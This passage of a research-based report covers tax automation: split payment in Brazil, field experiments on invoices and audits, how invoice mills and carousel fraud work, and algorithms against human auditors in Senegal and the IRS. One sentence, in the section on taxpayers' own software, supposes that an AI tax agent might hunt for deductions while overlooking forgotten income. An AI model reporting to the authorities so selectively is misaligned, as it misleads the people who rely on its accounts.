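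4. The payment company sends R$13 to the government and the other R$176 to the maker, immediately or within three working days.

The government has received R$39, which is 26% of R$150. The maker has paid R$126 and received R$176, so its margin is still R$50. It has not filled in a return for this sale, and no official has handled the payment. Split payment schemes in other countries have generally withheld the full tax on each sale (R$39 in this example) without subtracting the credit, which left firms short of cash.

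The Brazilian design also makes false invoices less useful. A buyer gets the credit only once the tax has been paid, so a shell company can't create a credit out of an invoice alone. Nor does an honest buyer lose the credit when a supplier fails to pay the tax, as can happen in India. All this depends on the buyer paying electronically, for example by card or through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. If the buyer pays in cash, the seller holds the tax again.

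By early December 2026 no Brazilian firm had to use split payment. Invoices issued in 2026 show the two new taxes, but firms don't pay them yet, according to the tax authority's *Manual Plataforma CBS*. The government will start charging the CBS in January 2027 and had planned to have split payment fully working by then. It postponed the full rollout at the financial sector's request, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Sistema de arrecadação da reforma tributária, split payment não fica pronto* (2026).

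Under the new plan, split payment will become compulsory between firms in 2028 at the earliest. More than 200 financial institutions have to adapt their systems first, according to Diário do Nordeste's *'Split payment', previsto na Reforma Tributária, é adiada para 2028* (2026). Juliano Neves, an official at the tax authority, said he couldn't give an exact date because it depended on the payment companies. Split payment will be optional in 2027, while the tax authority adds one payment method at a time. Most firms will still pay at the end of the month, but a buyer can choose to send the tax directly to the government and pay the seller the rest. *Simples Nacional fica fora do split payment em 2027* (Azevedo, 2026) reports that very small firms in Brazil's simplified tax scheme will stay outside split payment that year.

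Even the calculation of the tax may need to be phased in. In November 2026 the government said it would ask Congress to let firms pay an estimate of the CBS in the first months and adjust it later, according to Peduzzi (2026), *Governo apresentará texto que facilita adaptação à reforma tributária*.

### Tax inside everyday software

The OECD wants to extend the payroll model to other taxes, an idea it calls Tax Administration 3.0 and set out in a 2020 report. Today a shopkeeper uses software to sell, keep accounts and take payments, then extracts the figures and reports them to the tax authority. Under the OECD's plan, the same software would also calculate the tax, and perhaps pay it, as each sale happens. OECD's *Tax Administration 3.0* (2025), a follow-up on how to carry out the plan, gives payroll software as the main example of a system that already works this way.

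Singapore comes close to this for individuals. Its tax authority offers most of them a "no-filing service", in which they receive a bill that software has calculated from data supplied by employers, banks, charities and other government agencies. The data includes some self-employed income, such as private-hire drivers' earnings.

For business taxes, the authority has to let outside software connect to its systems. More than 80% of authorities in the 2024 survey were building such connections, and over three-quarters of these had opened them to outside developers. Around 80% received some data besides payroll directly from firms' systems. Calculating the tax is much harder than sending data, because the software also needs the tax rules in a form it can apply. Some authorities are experimenting with legislation written as code. Officials would still have to decide what the rules mean in cases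 the legislators hadn't thought of.

Taxpayers may also use their own software. At a conference in September 2026, Mark Sawade, the chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, predicted that people would eventually ask a personal AI agent to fill in their tax return, and that it would deal with the government's agents. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that he and Jonathon Thorpe of Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, thought this was still a long way off. They were worried about how an agent would prove whom it acts for, and who would be liable for its mistakes. An agent could fill some of the gaps in a pre-filled return by going through receipts that the tax authority has never seen. But because it would be working for the taxpayer, it might look harder for deductions than for forgotten income.

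### Which incomes resist automation?

Tax on self-employment is difficult to automate because it is charged on profit. A payment company can report that a plumber took 60,000 by card, but it doesn't know what the plumber spent on pipes or how much of the work van's use was private. A government can avoid having to measure costs by letting everyone in a trade deduct a fixed percentage of sales. The tax is then easy to calculate, but plumbers with high costs pay too much and those with low costs pay too little.

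A capital gain is the difference between two prices, and the earlier one may be decades old. If someone sells shares for 10,000 that cost 8,000 in 1998, a 20% tax on the gain comes to 400. The bank that handles the sale knows the sale price, but it may have no record of the purchase price if the owner inherited the shares or bought them through another broker. Withholding 20% of the sale price to be safe would take 2,000, the entire gain. The owner also chooses when to sell, and until then there is no payment to withhold tax from. Shares in a family firm may not have a market price, whereas software can estimate the value of an ordinary house.

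The profit a company declares in each country depends partly on the prices it charges its own subsidiaries. Suppose a company makes a medicine for 20 a box in a high-tax country and sells it for 30 to its subsidiary in a low-tax country, which sells it to hospitals for 100. The company declares a profit of 10 in the high-tax country and 70 in the low-tax one. If it had charged its subsidiary 90, the two profits would be reversed. Either invoice would be genuine and would match in any database. Tax law generally requires the price that unrelated firms would have agreed, but if nobody else makes the medicine, there may be no such price to look up. Officials in the high-tax country then have to argue over the price with the company's advisers, and often with the other country's tax authority, which would lose revenue if the price were raised.

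## Does automation raise revenue, and how do taxpayers get around it?

Tax revenue usually rises after a country introduces electronic invoices, but it also rises when prices go up or the economy grows. To separate these effects, researchers compare firms that have had to adopt a new system with similar firms that haven't yet, or send warning letters to taxpayers chosen at random. Most of these studies find that firms declare more sales. The tax they pay often rises by less, because a firm that can no longer hide its sales can still exaggerate its costs, buy a false invoice or ignore the tax authority's letters.

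### Which income do people hide?

The best evidence on third-party reporting comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Random sampling avoids a bias in ordinary audits, which exaggerate how much people cheat because they usually target suspicious returns.

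Taxpayers hid almost none of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but more than 40% of self-reported income. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported most of the income. The true figure for self-reported income is probably higher, since even a thorough auditor can't find every cash payment.

The next year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves of the sample. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither had any effect on third-party-reported income, where people had hidden almost nothing.

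A VAT invoice between two firms works similarly, because the buyer's copy is evidence of the seller's sale. In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested how much this matters in Chile, when most firms there still kept handwritten books. The tax authority sent a letter suggesting a higher risk of audit to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, and Pomeranz compared them with about 307,000 that received no letter. The letter raised the median VAT payment by 7.6% over the next four months, and the effect wore off after about 15 months. The increase came from the audit threat, since median payments didn't clearly change among firms that received a letter about honesty or one with irrelevant information.

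Firms responded mainly by declaring more sales to consumers. Among 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms, the letter raised the share that declared higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor can more easily uncover a hidden sale if the buyer has a copy of the invoice, so if firms had been hiding both types of sale equally, the threat should have had more effect on sales to other firms. It had less, which suggests that firms had already been declaring most of their sales to other firms.

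In a second experiment, the authority took 5,600 very small firms suspected of evasion and warned half of them that it would audit them in a few months. The warned firms' suppliers then paid more VAT, but their customers did not. A firm that expects an audit wants proper invoices for its purchases, and these invoices expose its suppliers' sales. Because of administrative delays and a large earthquake, auditors reached only about 27% of the 5,600 firms, but the warned and unwarned firms they reached were similar in almost every respect.

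Pomeranz considers it misleading to call VAT self-enforcing, as economists often do, because the invoices deter evasion only if firms think somebody may check them. In the suspected firms, the invoices did little to deter evasion until the warning arrived.

### What did computerised invoices add in China and Peru?

The second phase of China's Golden Tax Project replaced handwritten invoices nationwide within about two years. This left no region without the reform for comparison, so Fan and colleagues compared industries. At the time, Chinese firms could deduct the VAT on materials but got no deduction for wages, rent or machinery. A firm that spent mostly on wages therefore had few genuine deductions and more to gain from inventing some. If computerised invoices prevented false deductions, VAT payments should have risen most in industries with few genuine ones.

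This happened in their data on large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. Deductions fell and declared sales hardly changed, so faster growth in these industries probably doesn't explain the result. Fan and colleagues calculate that the reform accounted for about 13.7% of the growth in China's VAT revenue over the period. They think this estimate is too low, because firms in the comparison industries could also claim some false deductions.

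An earlier version of the study, *Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* (2018), estimated a much larger effect, crediting the reform with 27.1% of VAT revenue over the following five years. It also found that the gains shrank over time, as one would expect if some firms gradually found other ways to evade. It seems fairly certain that the reform raised revenue, but the estimated size of the effect depends a lot on the method.

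Peru introduced e-invoicing in waves, starting with its largest firms. In *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance*, Bellon, Chang and colleagues (2019) followed about 78,000 firms and compared those whose deadline had passed with those whose deadline was still to come. In the first year, e-invoicing raised declared sales by 6.6%, declared purchases by 4.5% and value added (roughly the difference between them) by 5.9%. Firms took on few extra workers, so they were probably declaring more of what they already produced.

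The VAT they paid rose by about 4.5% in that year, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. More than a third of the firms had unused VAT credits from earlier years that they could set against the extra tax. By the fourth quarter after the deadline, payments were about 10% higher, a statistically significant increase.

Nearly all of the improvement came from smaller firms, whose VAT payments rose by over 5% in the first year. Bellon and colleagues suggest that small firms had been able to hide more because auditors rarely visit them and they do much of their business in cash. Firms in retail, construction and business services responded, but manufacturers did not.

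The study leaves out about 7,400 firms that auditors had caught with fictitious or fraudulent transactions. The tax authority ordered these firms to adopt e-invoicing, most of them in one of the earliest waves, but no more than 20% did so, compared with over 80% in other waves. Many closed once audits began. The gains in Peru therefore come from ordinary firms.

### Can customers do the checking?

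A shop and its customer can both gain from hiding a sale. Suppose a table costs 400 plus 80 in VAT, and the shop offers it for 440 in cash without a receipt. The customer saves 40 and the shop keeps 40 more than it would after paying the tax.

The Brazilian state of São Paulo gave customers a reason to refuse such offers. Under its Nota Fiscal Paulista programme, people who asked for receipts got back part of the tax and took part in monthly lotteries. They could also check online whether the shop had reported the sale and complain if it hadn't. *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) compared retailers with wholesalers, whose customers were mostly other firms, and found that the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years.

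It may have worked partly because a shop needs every customer's cooperation to hide its sales. A shopkeeper can make a private deal with a regular customer but can't trust thousands of strangers, any of whom might report the shop. Naritomi found evidence that the threat of being reported mattered. The lotteries also seem to have attracted people more than the value of the prizes would justify.

Revenue, net of the rewards the state paid, rose by 9.3%. This was less than half the increase in reported sales, partly because the shops also reported higher expenses.

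### Higher sales, higher costs

Ecuador's tax authority had collected digital records of firms' purchases since 2007 but didn't use them for large-scale checks until 2011. It then compared companies' income tax returns with their customers' purchase records, card payments and customs data. Over about eight months in 2011 and 2012, it sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than these sources implied. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, examined how the companies responded.

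Only 10–20% of the companies filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most companies ignored the request. Legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them.

Companies that responded were careful about how much they admitted. When the notice gave the authority's estimate of their revenue, they raised declared revenue by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy, and 36% of them matched the estimate exactly. When the notice gave no figure, they raised it by only 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy.

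They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The authority's letter gave the example of a company that declared $190,500 in revenue when the records showed $255,300. Suppose this company accepts the extra $64,800 and adds 96% of it to its costs. Its taxable profit then rises by about $2,600. At Ecuador's 25% tax rate, it owes about $650 more, instead of the $16,200 it would have owed if its declared costs hadn't changed (ignoring the share of profits that companies there must pay to their employees).

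The companies most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which could not be checked against other firms' records. Some of these costs may have been real. Auditors in Ecuador look for unusually low profit margins, so a company that hides sales may also leave out genuine costs to make its margin look normal. But the authority can't tell genuine costs from invented ones without an audit.

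There are signs of the same pattern in India. In *Impact of Third-party Reporting on Corporate Tax Evasion*, Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2025) used tax records to study businesses after GST began, and found that reported revenues and costs both rose. This could also happen if firms were genuinely moving into the formal economy, because a firm that starts to declare all its sales also wants to deduct all its purchases.

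The Wire's *How the GST Created a Formalisation Cascade* is more optimistic about the tax. Firms that wanted credits needed suppliers who issued invoices, and those suppliers in turn needed invoices from their own suppliers. The article compares the GST's initial effect to that of Pomeranz's letters in Chile, but says the GST's effect kept growing as it spread up the supply chain. It concludes that self-enforcing mechanisms are preferable to audits and monitoring.

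In Chile, invoices worked best when firms expected an audit, so the evidence there doesn't support a sharp choice between the two. GST also replaced a set of older taxes at once, so it is hard to credit the improvement to invoices alone.

### How does an invoice mill make money?

A firm that needs evidence for its invented costs can buy invoices from an invoice mill, a shell company that exists only to issue them. Suppose VAT is 20% and a furniture maker sells tables for 2,500 and buys timber for 1,000. It owes 500 in VAT on its sales, less a credit of 200 for the VAT on its timber, which leaves 300.

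1. The maker buys an invoice from the mill for another 1,000 of timber plus 200 in VAT. There is no timber.
2. The maker transfers 1,200 to the mill's bank account, so that the purchase looks real. The mill returns 1,150 in cash and keeps 50 as its fee.
3. The maker claims an extra credit of 200 and pays 100 in VAT instead of 300.
4. It also deducts the 1,000 from its profit. If the tax on profits is 25%, this saves another 250.
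5. The mill owes the state 200 in VAT on its sale. It may disappear without paying, or offset the debt with an invoice from a second shell company, which disappears instead.

The maker has saved 450 in tax for a fee of 50. It also has 1,150 in cash. If it uses the cash to pay workers off the books, it saves payroll taxes too, and the workers may not declare their wages.

Fraudsters can do something similar with real goods by exploiting VAT-free sales between firms in different EU countries. In the following example, a trader imports phones for 100,000 and the VAT rate is again 20%.

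| Firm | Buys for, before VAT | Sells for, before VAT | VAT charged to the buyer | Net VAT paid to the state | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing trader | 100,000 | 95,000 | 19,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Middleman | 95,000 | 97,000 | 19,400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Exporter | 97,000 | 100,000 | 0 | −19,400 (a refund) | 3,000 |

The missing trader sells the phones at a loss but disappears with the 19,000 in VAT. The exporter sells them abroad without VAT and claims a refund of the 19,400 that it paid to the middleman. Between them, the three firms gain the 19,000 that the state loses. The same phones can come back into the country and be sold through the same chain again, which is why investigators call this carousel fraud. The middleman may be an honest firm that bought the phones at a good price without knowing about the fraud.

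Matching invoices won't expose carousel fraud or an invoice mill, so the tax authority has to look at the whole network of firms. Mittra, Siwale and colleagues suggest in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* that AI may be better at this, because it can map the links between firms along a supply chain.

### Finding bogus firms in Delhi

India's tax officers find many invoice mills but recover little of the money. In the financial year to March 2025 they detected about 25,000 fake firms, which had passed on about 615 billion rupees in false credits, and recovered about 19 billion rupees, or 3%. The 615 billion probably overstates the lost revenue, because a chain of shell companies can pass on the same credit several times. But even if the true loss was a fifth of that figure, the officers recovered less than a sixth of the loss.

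Researchers in Delhi worked with the tax administration to use machine learning to find the mills, bogus firms that were costing the government there an estimated $300 million a year. They trained a model on several years of VAT returns, including data on who had sold to whom. The model relied on signs that an auditor could easily miss in a single firm's return, such as groups of firms that sold to each other in a circle and profit margins that no real business could have.

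According to Mittra and colleagues, the model identified bogus firms accurately, and acting on its results could have recovered an estimated $15–40 million a year. But revenue did not rise significantly in the field trial. The researchers blame the audit teams' lack of resources and institutional obstacles that kept the teams from acting on the results.

More inspectors might have helped, but an invoice mill is a poor target. It may have no premises, stock or money by the time inspectors arrive, and its owners can register another company. Its customers are easier to pursue because many are real businesses with something to lose.

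Ecuador tried this approach with the clients of what its officials call ghost firms. The tax authority identified these clients and warned that it might audit them. Mittra and colleagues report that the additional tax they filed rose by 81% compared with the period before the warnings. The clients also began to ask their other suppliers for invoices. These notices seem to have worked better than Ecuador's earlier ones about missing revenue. One possible reason is that a ghost firm's client can't easily replace a false purchase with another deduction once the authority is examining its costs.

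### When the software pays refunds

A firm that claims a false credit usually pays less tax than it owes, whereas a false refund claim leads the state to pay out money, and the claimant doesn't need a real business.

Australia lost about A$2 billion, mostly in 2021 and 2022, to false refund claims for its goods and services tax. About 57,000 people invented a business, registered it online, and claimed refunds of tax on purchases they had never made, at an average of about A$35,000 each. People shared instructions on social media, and many of those who made false claims had no experience of tax fraud. The tax office says it stopped other false claims worth about A$2.7 billion before paying them.

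Australian firms report their total sales and purchases but don't send in the invoices behind them. The software could check that a claim added up but had no supplier records to compare it with. A clearance system would have made the fraud harder, because each claimant would have needed a registered supplier to issue the invoices. It wouldn't have stopped an organised group with its own invoice mill.

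A tax authority can also hold back refunds until an official has reviewed them. But honest exporters and new businesses often pay more VAT on their purchases than they collect on their sales, and some would run out of cash while they waited. Checks can also strongly discourage claims. In Chile, at the time of Pomeranz's study, requesting a refund triggered an automatic audit, and few firms requested one, preferring to carry their credits forward to the next month. A government that wants to pay refunds within days has to decide which claims to trust before anyone can investigate them.

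### Cash and the informal economy

Electronic cash registers that send each sale to the tax authority have had very different results across Africa. Mittra and colleagues report that VAT revenue rose by 5.4% in Rwanda after the devices arrived, and by 48% in Ethiopia. Revenue didn't rise in Kenya or Zambia, and there are early signs that it fell in Zambia. Most countries that introduced the devices said firms had found ways round them, especially where enforcement was weak.

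E-invoicing can push firms towards hiding sales. In Uganda, firms reported 39% lower sales after it began, according to Lees in *The Panopticon Taxman*. They may have switched from claiming false credits to hiding sales to keep their VAT bills down. Suppose a firm charges 100 in VAT on its sales and claims 80 in credits, 40 of them false, so it pays 20. If e-invoicing blocks the false credits, its bill rises to 60. By hiding 40% of its sales, the firm can reduce the VAT it reports to 60, subtract its 40 of genuine credits, and pay 20 again.

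Lees also found that more firms had begun filing monthly VAT returns. Many of these firms had previously filed only for corporate income tax. So the reform brought new firms into the VAT system, even if some existing taxpayers hid more.

The most informal businesses hardly appear in these studies. The Peruvian sample excluded unregistered firms and those with annual sales below about $175,000. In developing countries, the informal sector accounts for about 40% of GDP on average, according to a 2010 estimate that Pomeranz quotes. Many of these businesses are too small to owe much tax, but their suppliers and customers can use them to hide larger sums. For example, a wholesaler can hide its sales to unregistered shops because those shops don't want invoices.

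Digital reporting may also give small firms a reason to stay unregistered. More than 40 countries now require firms to report each transaction, many of them in real time, according to the International Growth Centre's *When enforcement goes digital* (2025). Waseem (2025), a working paper of the same name, finds that such rules raise substantial revenue in both rich and poor countries, but that their costs fall most heavily on small firms. Mittra and colleagues report from this research that small firms can spend more on complying than they remit in VAT. The International Growth Centre therefore recommends size thresholds and simpler rules for small firms. A threshold leaves some sales unrecorded, and a business close to it may hide sales or split in two to stay below it.

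Besides relying on invoices, Chile regularly sent officials to all retail shops to check their books and see whether customers received correct receipts. Pomeranz's letters still had the most effect on reported sales to consumers, which suggests that shops had been hiding a good deal despite the visits.

### Does more data close the gap?

The European Commission estimates each member country's VAT gap, the difference between the VAT due by law and the VAT the government collects. The gap includes tax lost to bankruptcies and mistakes as well as fraud. A Commission report published in December 2025 put the 2023 gap at about 30% in Romania and 11% in Greece, compared with an EU average of 9.5%.

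Greece's tax gap was above 20% in 2019. Greek firms began sending invoice data to the tax authority's myDATA platform in 2021, but Greeks also started paying by card much more often during the pandemic, which exposed sales that shops could once have hidden. The figures don't show how much each change affected the gap. Romania didn't require firms in general to report business-to-business invoices electronically until January 2024, so its 30% gap shows how much room the new system has to improve collection but not yet whether it works.

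Italy is a better test of whether data is enough to close the VAT gap. Nearly all domestic invoices have passed through its national exchange since 2019, yet in 2023 the gap was still more than a tenth of the VAT due. Some of this is tax that firms declared but couldn't pay, and some is tax on sales for which nobody issued an invoice.

A tax authority may not look for mismatches that are visible in its data. In Uganda, buyers and sellers reported different amounts for the same month's trade in 79% of cases, and Mittra and colleagues say the tax authority had not noticed. Many of these differences may be honest mistakes, but fraud is hard to spot among so many errors. ICTD, a research centre that studies tax in lower-income countries, has asked whether e-invoicing will prove to be "another white elephant". It found some encouragement in Rwanda, where officials have since set up a system that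 automatically compares the sales on firms' income tax returns with the totals from their electronic billing machines.

Rwanda also provides some of the best evidence on how data and audits work together. Kotsogiannis (2025) used the country's VAT returns and audit records from 2012 to 2019 and found that firms paid more VAT after adopting e-invoicing. Most of this increase came from firms that had been audited. Audits deterred later evasion more effectively once there was a digital record of each sale.

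## Can software replace the auditor?

Invoices work better when firms expect an audit. An audit involves several kinds of work, and software may be able to do some of them without the others. Take a restaurant that reports low sales and pays rent to its owner's brother. Someone has to select it from thousands of firms, and someone has to estimate values that have no recorded market price, such as a fair rent for the building. The auditor then checks the records and questions people, asking, for example, why the restaurant buys enough rice for 200 meals a day but reports selling 90. If the owner appeals the bill, the tax authority has to defend its decision with evidence and law.

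In large field experiments in Senegal, inspectors did better than software at choosing firms to audit, but software did better than officials at valuing buildings.

### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues divided Senegal's annual audit programme in two. Tax inspectors chose half of the firms, and a risk score determined the other half. Such a score adds up warning signs, like a gap between the sales a firm declares and the purchases its customers report.

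The audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, although one argument for using a score is that it stops inspectors from sparing their friends.

A version from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, also by Bachas and colleagues, gives 18 points and 89% instead. The lower figures are probably the current ones, because *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats them alongside code that a World Bank team has checked. The inspectors do much better in both versions.

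The 17-point gap matters because inspectors still had to carry out the audits. Some may have put off cases they hadn't chosen and didn't think were worth auditing. Inspectors may also know things about a firm that no database contains, for example that it has just opened a second warehouse.

Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model, which finds its own patterns in the data instead of following fixed rules, would have detected only moderately more evasion than the algorithm used. They attribute the inspectors' success to expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

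### Valuing buildings in Dakar

Senegal's property tax is a percentage of the annual rent a building earns or could earn. Few owners report rents or sales to the state, so someone has to estimate that rent. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested two ways of estimating it during the first digital property census of Dakar, the capital.

They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, to one of two methods. In half, field staff asked occupants about the rent and used their own judgement. In the other half, staff entered 18 features they could see from the street, such as the type of fence and the state of the walls. An algorithm combined these features with the building's location and its area, which experts had measured from satellite images.

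Licensed property assessors valued a sample of the same buildings, so the researchers could compare the methods on 2,289 properties. Ideally, the government would send such assessors to every building, but they charge ten times what it pays its field staff.

The researchers also tried a simpler formula that used nothing from the field staff:

ln(annual rental value) = constant + β × ln(built area) + γ × number of floors + neighbourhood effect

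Here β is roughly the percentage by which the value rises when the built area rises by 1%. In one version fitted to the assessors' values, β was 0.52, so doubling the area raised the value by about 43% if nothing else changed. A similar formula fitted to the field staff's own valuations gave a β of 0.36, or about 28% for a doubling. The staff gave too little weight to both size and neighbourhood.

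The next table shows the typical tax bill under each method as a percentage of the rental value the assessors found. Expensive buildings should face a higher rate because owners who live in their property get a reduction on the first part of its value.

| Method of valuation | Cheapest fifth of properties (%) | Most expensive fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors' values, with the tax law applied correctly | 4.4 | 8.6 |
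| Field staff's judgement | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Algorithm using the field staff's entries | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Formula using nothing from the field staff | 5.4 | 6.6 |

When the staff relied on their own judgement, the owners of the most expensive buildings paid a lower rate than the owners of the cheapest. The algorithm that used the 18 features entered by the staff cut the average error by 45%, while the formula that ignored them cut it by 56%. The features should have made the valuations slightly more accurate, but the staff often entered them wrongly, especially the type of cladding, which they had to choose from six options.

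The winning formula still relied on assessors to count each building's floors. Better satellite images could supply a building's height instead, and Knebelmann and colleagues got similar results when they left height out.

One might also object that the researchers used assessors' valuations both to fit the algorithms and to judge them. To address this, they tested the algorithms on buildings left out of the fitting, and the results hardly changed. They also refitted the algorithms to rents and values that owners and tenants had given in surveys. These versions were less precise but still tended to beat the field staff.

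The owners of expensive buildings probably didn't bribe the staff to value them low. When the researchers showed the staff a photograph of an expensive property, with nothing to gain from a low answer, the average estimate was 31% of the true value. In the census, the staff valued buildings in the top fifth at a median of 23% of their true value, and they undervalued them about as badly when they hadn't met the owner. Most of the error therefore seems to come from not knowing what expensive property is worth. Sympathy also had some effect, since the staff valued the property in the photograph about 31% lower if they heard that the owner was retired.

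The field staff, however, were less likely than the algorithms to overvalue cheap buildings, and they did better when they had met the owner. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that if the government mainly wants to avoid overcharging poor owners, it should leave the cheapest fifth of buildings to field staff and use the formula for the rest.

The formula's better valuations raised the total amount assessed by 68%, but payments rose by only 15%, because most owners didn't pay their bills. Even so, the state collected 35 francs for each franc it spent on assessment, compared with 8.5 under the old method.

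### Why did the algorithm win one contest and lose the other?

The two experiments took place in the same country and shared an author, Bassirou Sarr of Senegal's finance ministry, but the software had a very different task in each.

| | Choosing firms to audit | Valuing buildings |
|---|---|---|
| What the software had to estimate | How much tax a firm is hiding | How much rent a building could earn |
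| What it was based on | A risk score that followed international practice | 4,916 valuations by licensed assessors |
| Whom it competed with | Highly skilled tax inspectors | Temporary staff with four days' training |
| Which did better | Inspectors | Software |

A building's size and location are visible from above, and its owner can't easily change either to get a lower bill. A firm that evades tax, however, tries to keep the evidence out of the data. If it learns which figures raise its risk score, it can report different ones.

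The Dakar algorithms also had thousands of correct answers to learn from. In audit selection, by contrast, the tax authority finds out how much a firm was hiding only by auditing it, and even an audit may miss some of the hidden amount. Suppose inspectors have audited 500 builders and no dentists. A model trained on those audits can learn to tell honest builders from dishonest ones, but it has no evidence about dentists. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It gets worse if the authority then audits only the firms the model recommends, because the later training data contain still more builders.

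The officials' skill also mattered. In Dakar, once the researchers excluded the 39% of field staff with the worst records, the others' judgement was no longer significantly less accurate than the algorithm that used staff entries. A government with few trained people therefore has more to gain from software, though it may also have poorer data.

Italian evidence suggests that machine learning can help a tax authority with good records choose whom to audit. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used returns and audits of Italian sole traders, with a method designed to allow for officials having chosen whom to audit. They estimated that replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases their model chose would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%, and the amount that taxpayers actually paid back by 29%.

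The Italian and Senegalese results conflict less than they might seem to. The Italian model would replace only the worst tenth of the officials' choices. It was also tested in a simulation based on past audits, as Knebelmann and colleagues point out, so no inspector had the chance to ignore its recommendations. A tax authority could use such a model to advise its inspectors, or let it choose most cases and leave the rest to them.

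### AI at the Internal Revenue Service

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has an unusual advantage in choosing audits. It examines a statistically representative set of returns through its National Research Program, so the data doesn't leave out groups that auditors rarely select. The agency's older scoring formula depends on these results.

Some of the IRS's newer models learn how the lines on a tax return normally relate to one another and pick out returns that don't fit, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency. For example, a model might flag a return with an ordinary salary and very large business losses. This lets the IRS look for new kinds of evasion without waiting years for audits to finish. But the models can flag honest returns that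 are unusual and miss false ones that look ordinary.

One of these models suggests three issues on a personal return for an auditor to examine. The auditor and a manager can add or drop issues. The model replaced a manual sorting process, which let the IRS move 14 staff to audit work. The agency estimated that their audits could add about $26 million a year in tax assessments. Another model scores medium-sized companies, and staff review its results before passing cases to auditors.

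The IRS also tested a model that chooses which personal returns to audit. The audits it chose produced more additional tax per hour of work, but more of them found nothing to change. Suppose the old method chooses ten returns and finds $1,000 of unpaid tax on each of eight, or $8,000 in all. If the new model also chooses ten and finds $4,000 on each of five, the total rises to $20,000, but the number of people audited with no change to their tax rises from two to five. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

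TIGTA also found that the IRS had no adequate way to tell whether its AI models worked better than the methods they replaced. The IRS had tested models before launch, but it wasn't consistently using the results of finished audits to check and improve them. Some of the largest partnership audits take years, so their results may come too late to help with a model the agency has already changed.

The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Of the 126, 43 dealt with compliance and fraud, but only 18 of those 43 were in operation. In most of them, the software gives a score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to open a case.

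Other IRS projects automate tasks outside the audit. Phone and chat bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. The IRS is also using AI to translate a core taxpayer database out of a 60-year-old programming language, which would reduce its need for staff who know that language. Two projects monitor the agency's employees for suspicious behaviour on its computer systems.

The IRS tried to expand its use of AI while losing more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and the cuts made the AI harder to build and use. The agency's research division lost 63 people who worked on AI, and the team overseeing AI lost over three-quarters of its staff. An official told GAO that the agency might drop one model for ranking returns because the programme might no longer have staff to audit them.

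The longer-term problem is that auditors produce the data the models learn from. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits they may not have enough results to train new models or to update old ones when tax laws change. If Congress creates a new deduction, for example, earlier returns contain no examples of people abusing it, so someone has to find the first cases for a model to learn from.

The agency also lacks records of how it checks its models. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a later inspector general report that found no testing documents for four of the five AI uses it examined. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency now has hundreds of AI uses and has not yet assessed the risks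 of some of them. The IRS promised that by November 2026 it would finish assessing the "high-impact" systems already in use. IRS policy also allows a senior official to approve high-impact pilot projects that skip some of the minimum safeguards.

Without such records, the agency would struggle to tell whether a model was singling out honest people with unusual finances. It would also find it hard to explain to a court or to Congress why it had chosen them.

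The IRS also chooses cases using many old software systems. The Star-Telegram, citing the trade publication Tax Notes, reports that the agency used more than 100 business systems and 700 methods to find its most valuable cases. The newspaper also reports that the IRS paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million for a contract to test three AI models. It was unclear whether the agency would continue the project.

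The head of the IRS now wants an "AI-first" agency that gets more out of its staff (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount hardly changed.

### Audits without meetings in India

India used to assign each taxpayer to a local officer, who could demand a meeting and perhaps a bribe. Under faceless assessment, which India began in 2019 and greatly expanded in 2020, the taxpayer and the officer normally don't meet or learn each other's names.

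1. The tax department selects a return for scrutiny. It increasingly does this with software that compares income tax returns with GST returns, e-invoices and e-way bills, according to Mondal (2026), in *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance*.
2. An automated system assigns the case to a team of officers, who may be in another part of the country.
3. The officers send questions through an online portal, and the taxpayer uploads answers and documents. Another team can make inquiries if the officers doubt them.
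4. If the officers mean to raise the tax, they send the taxpayer a notice with their reasons. The taxpayer can reply in writing and ask for a hearing by video.
5. The officers issue a written order, which the taxpayer can appeal.

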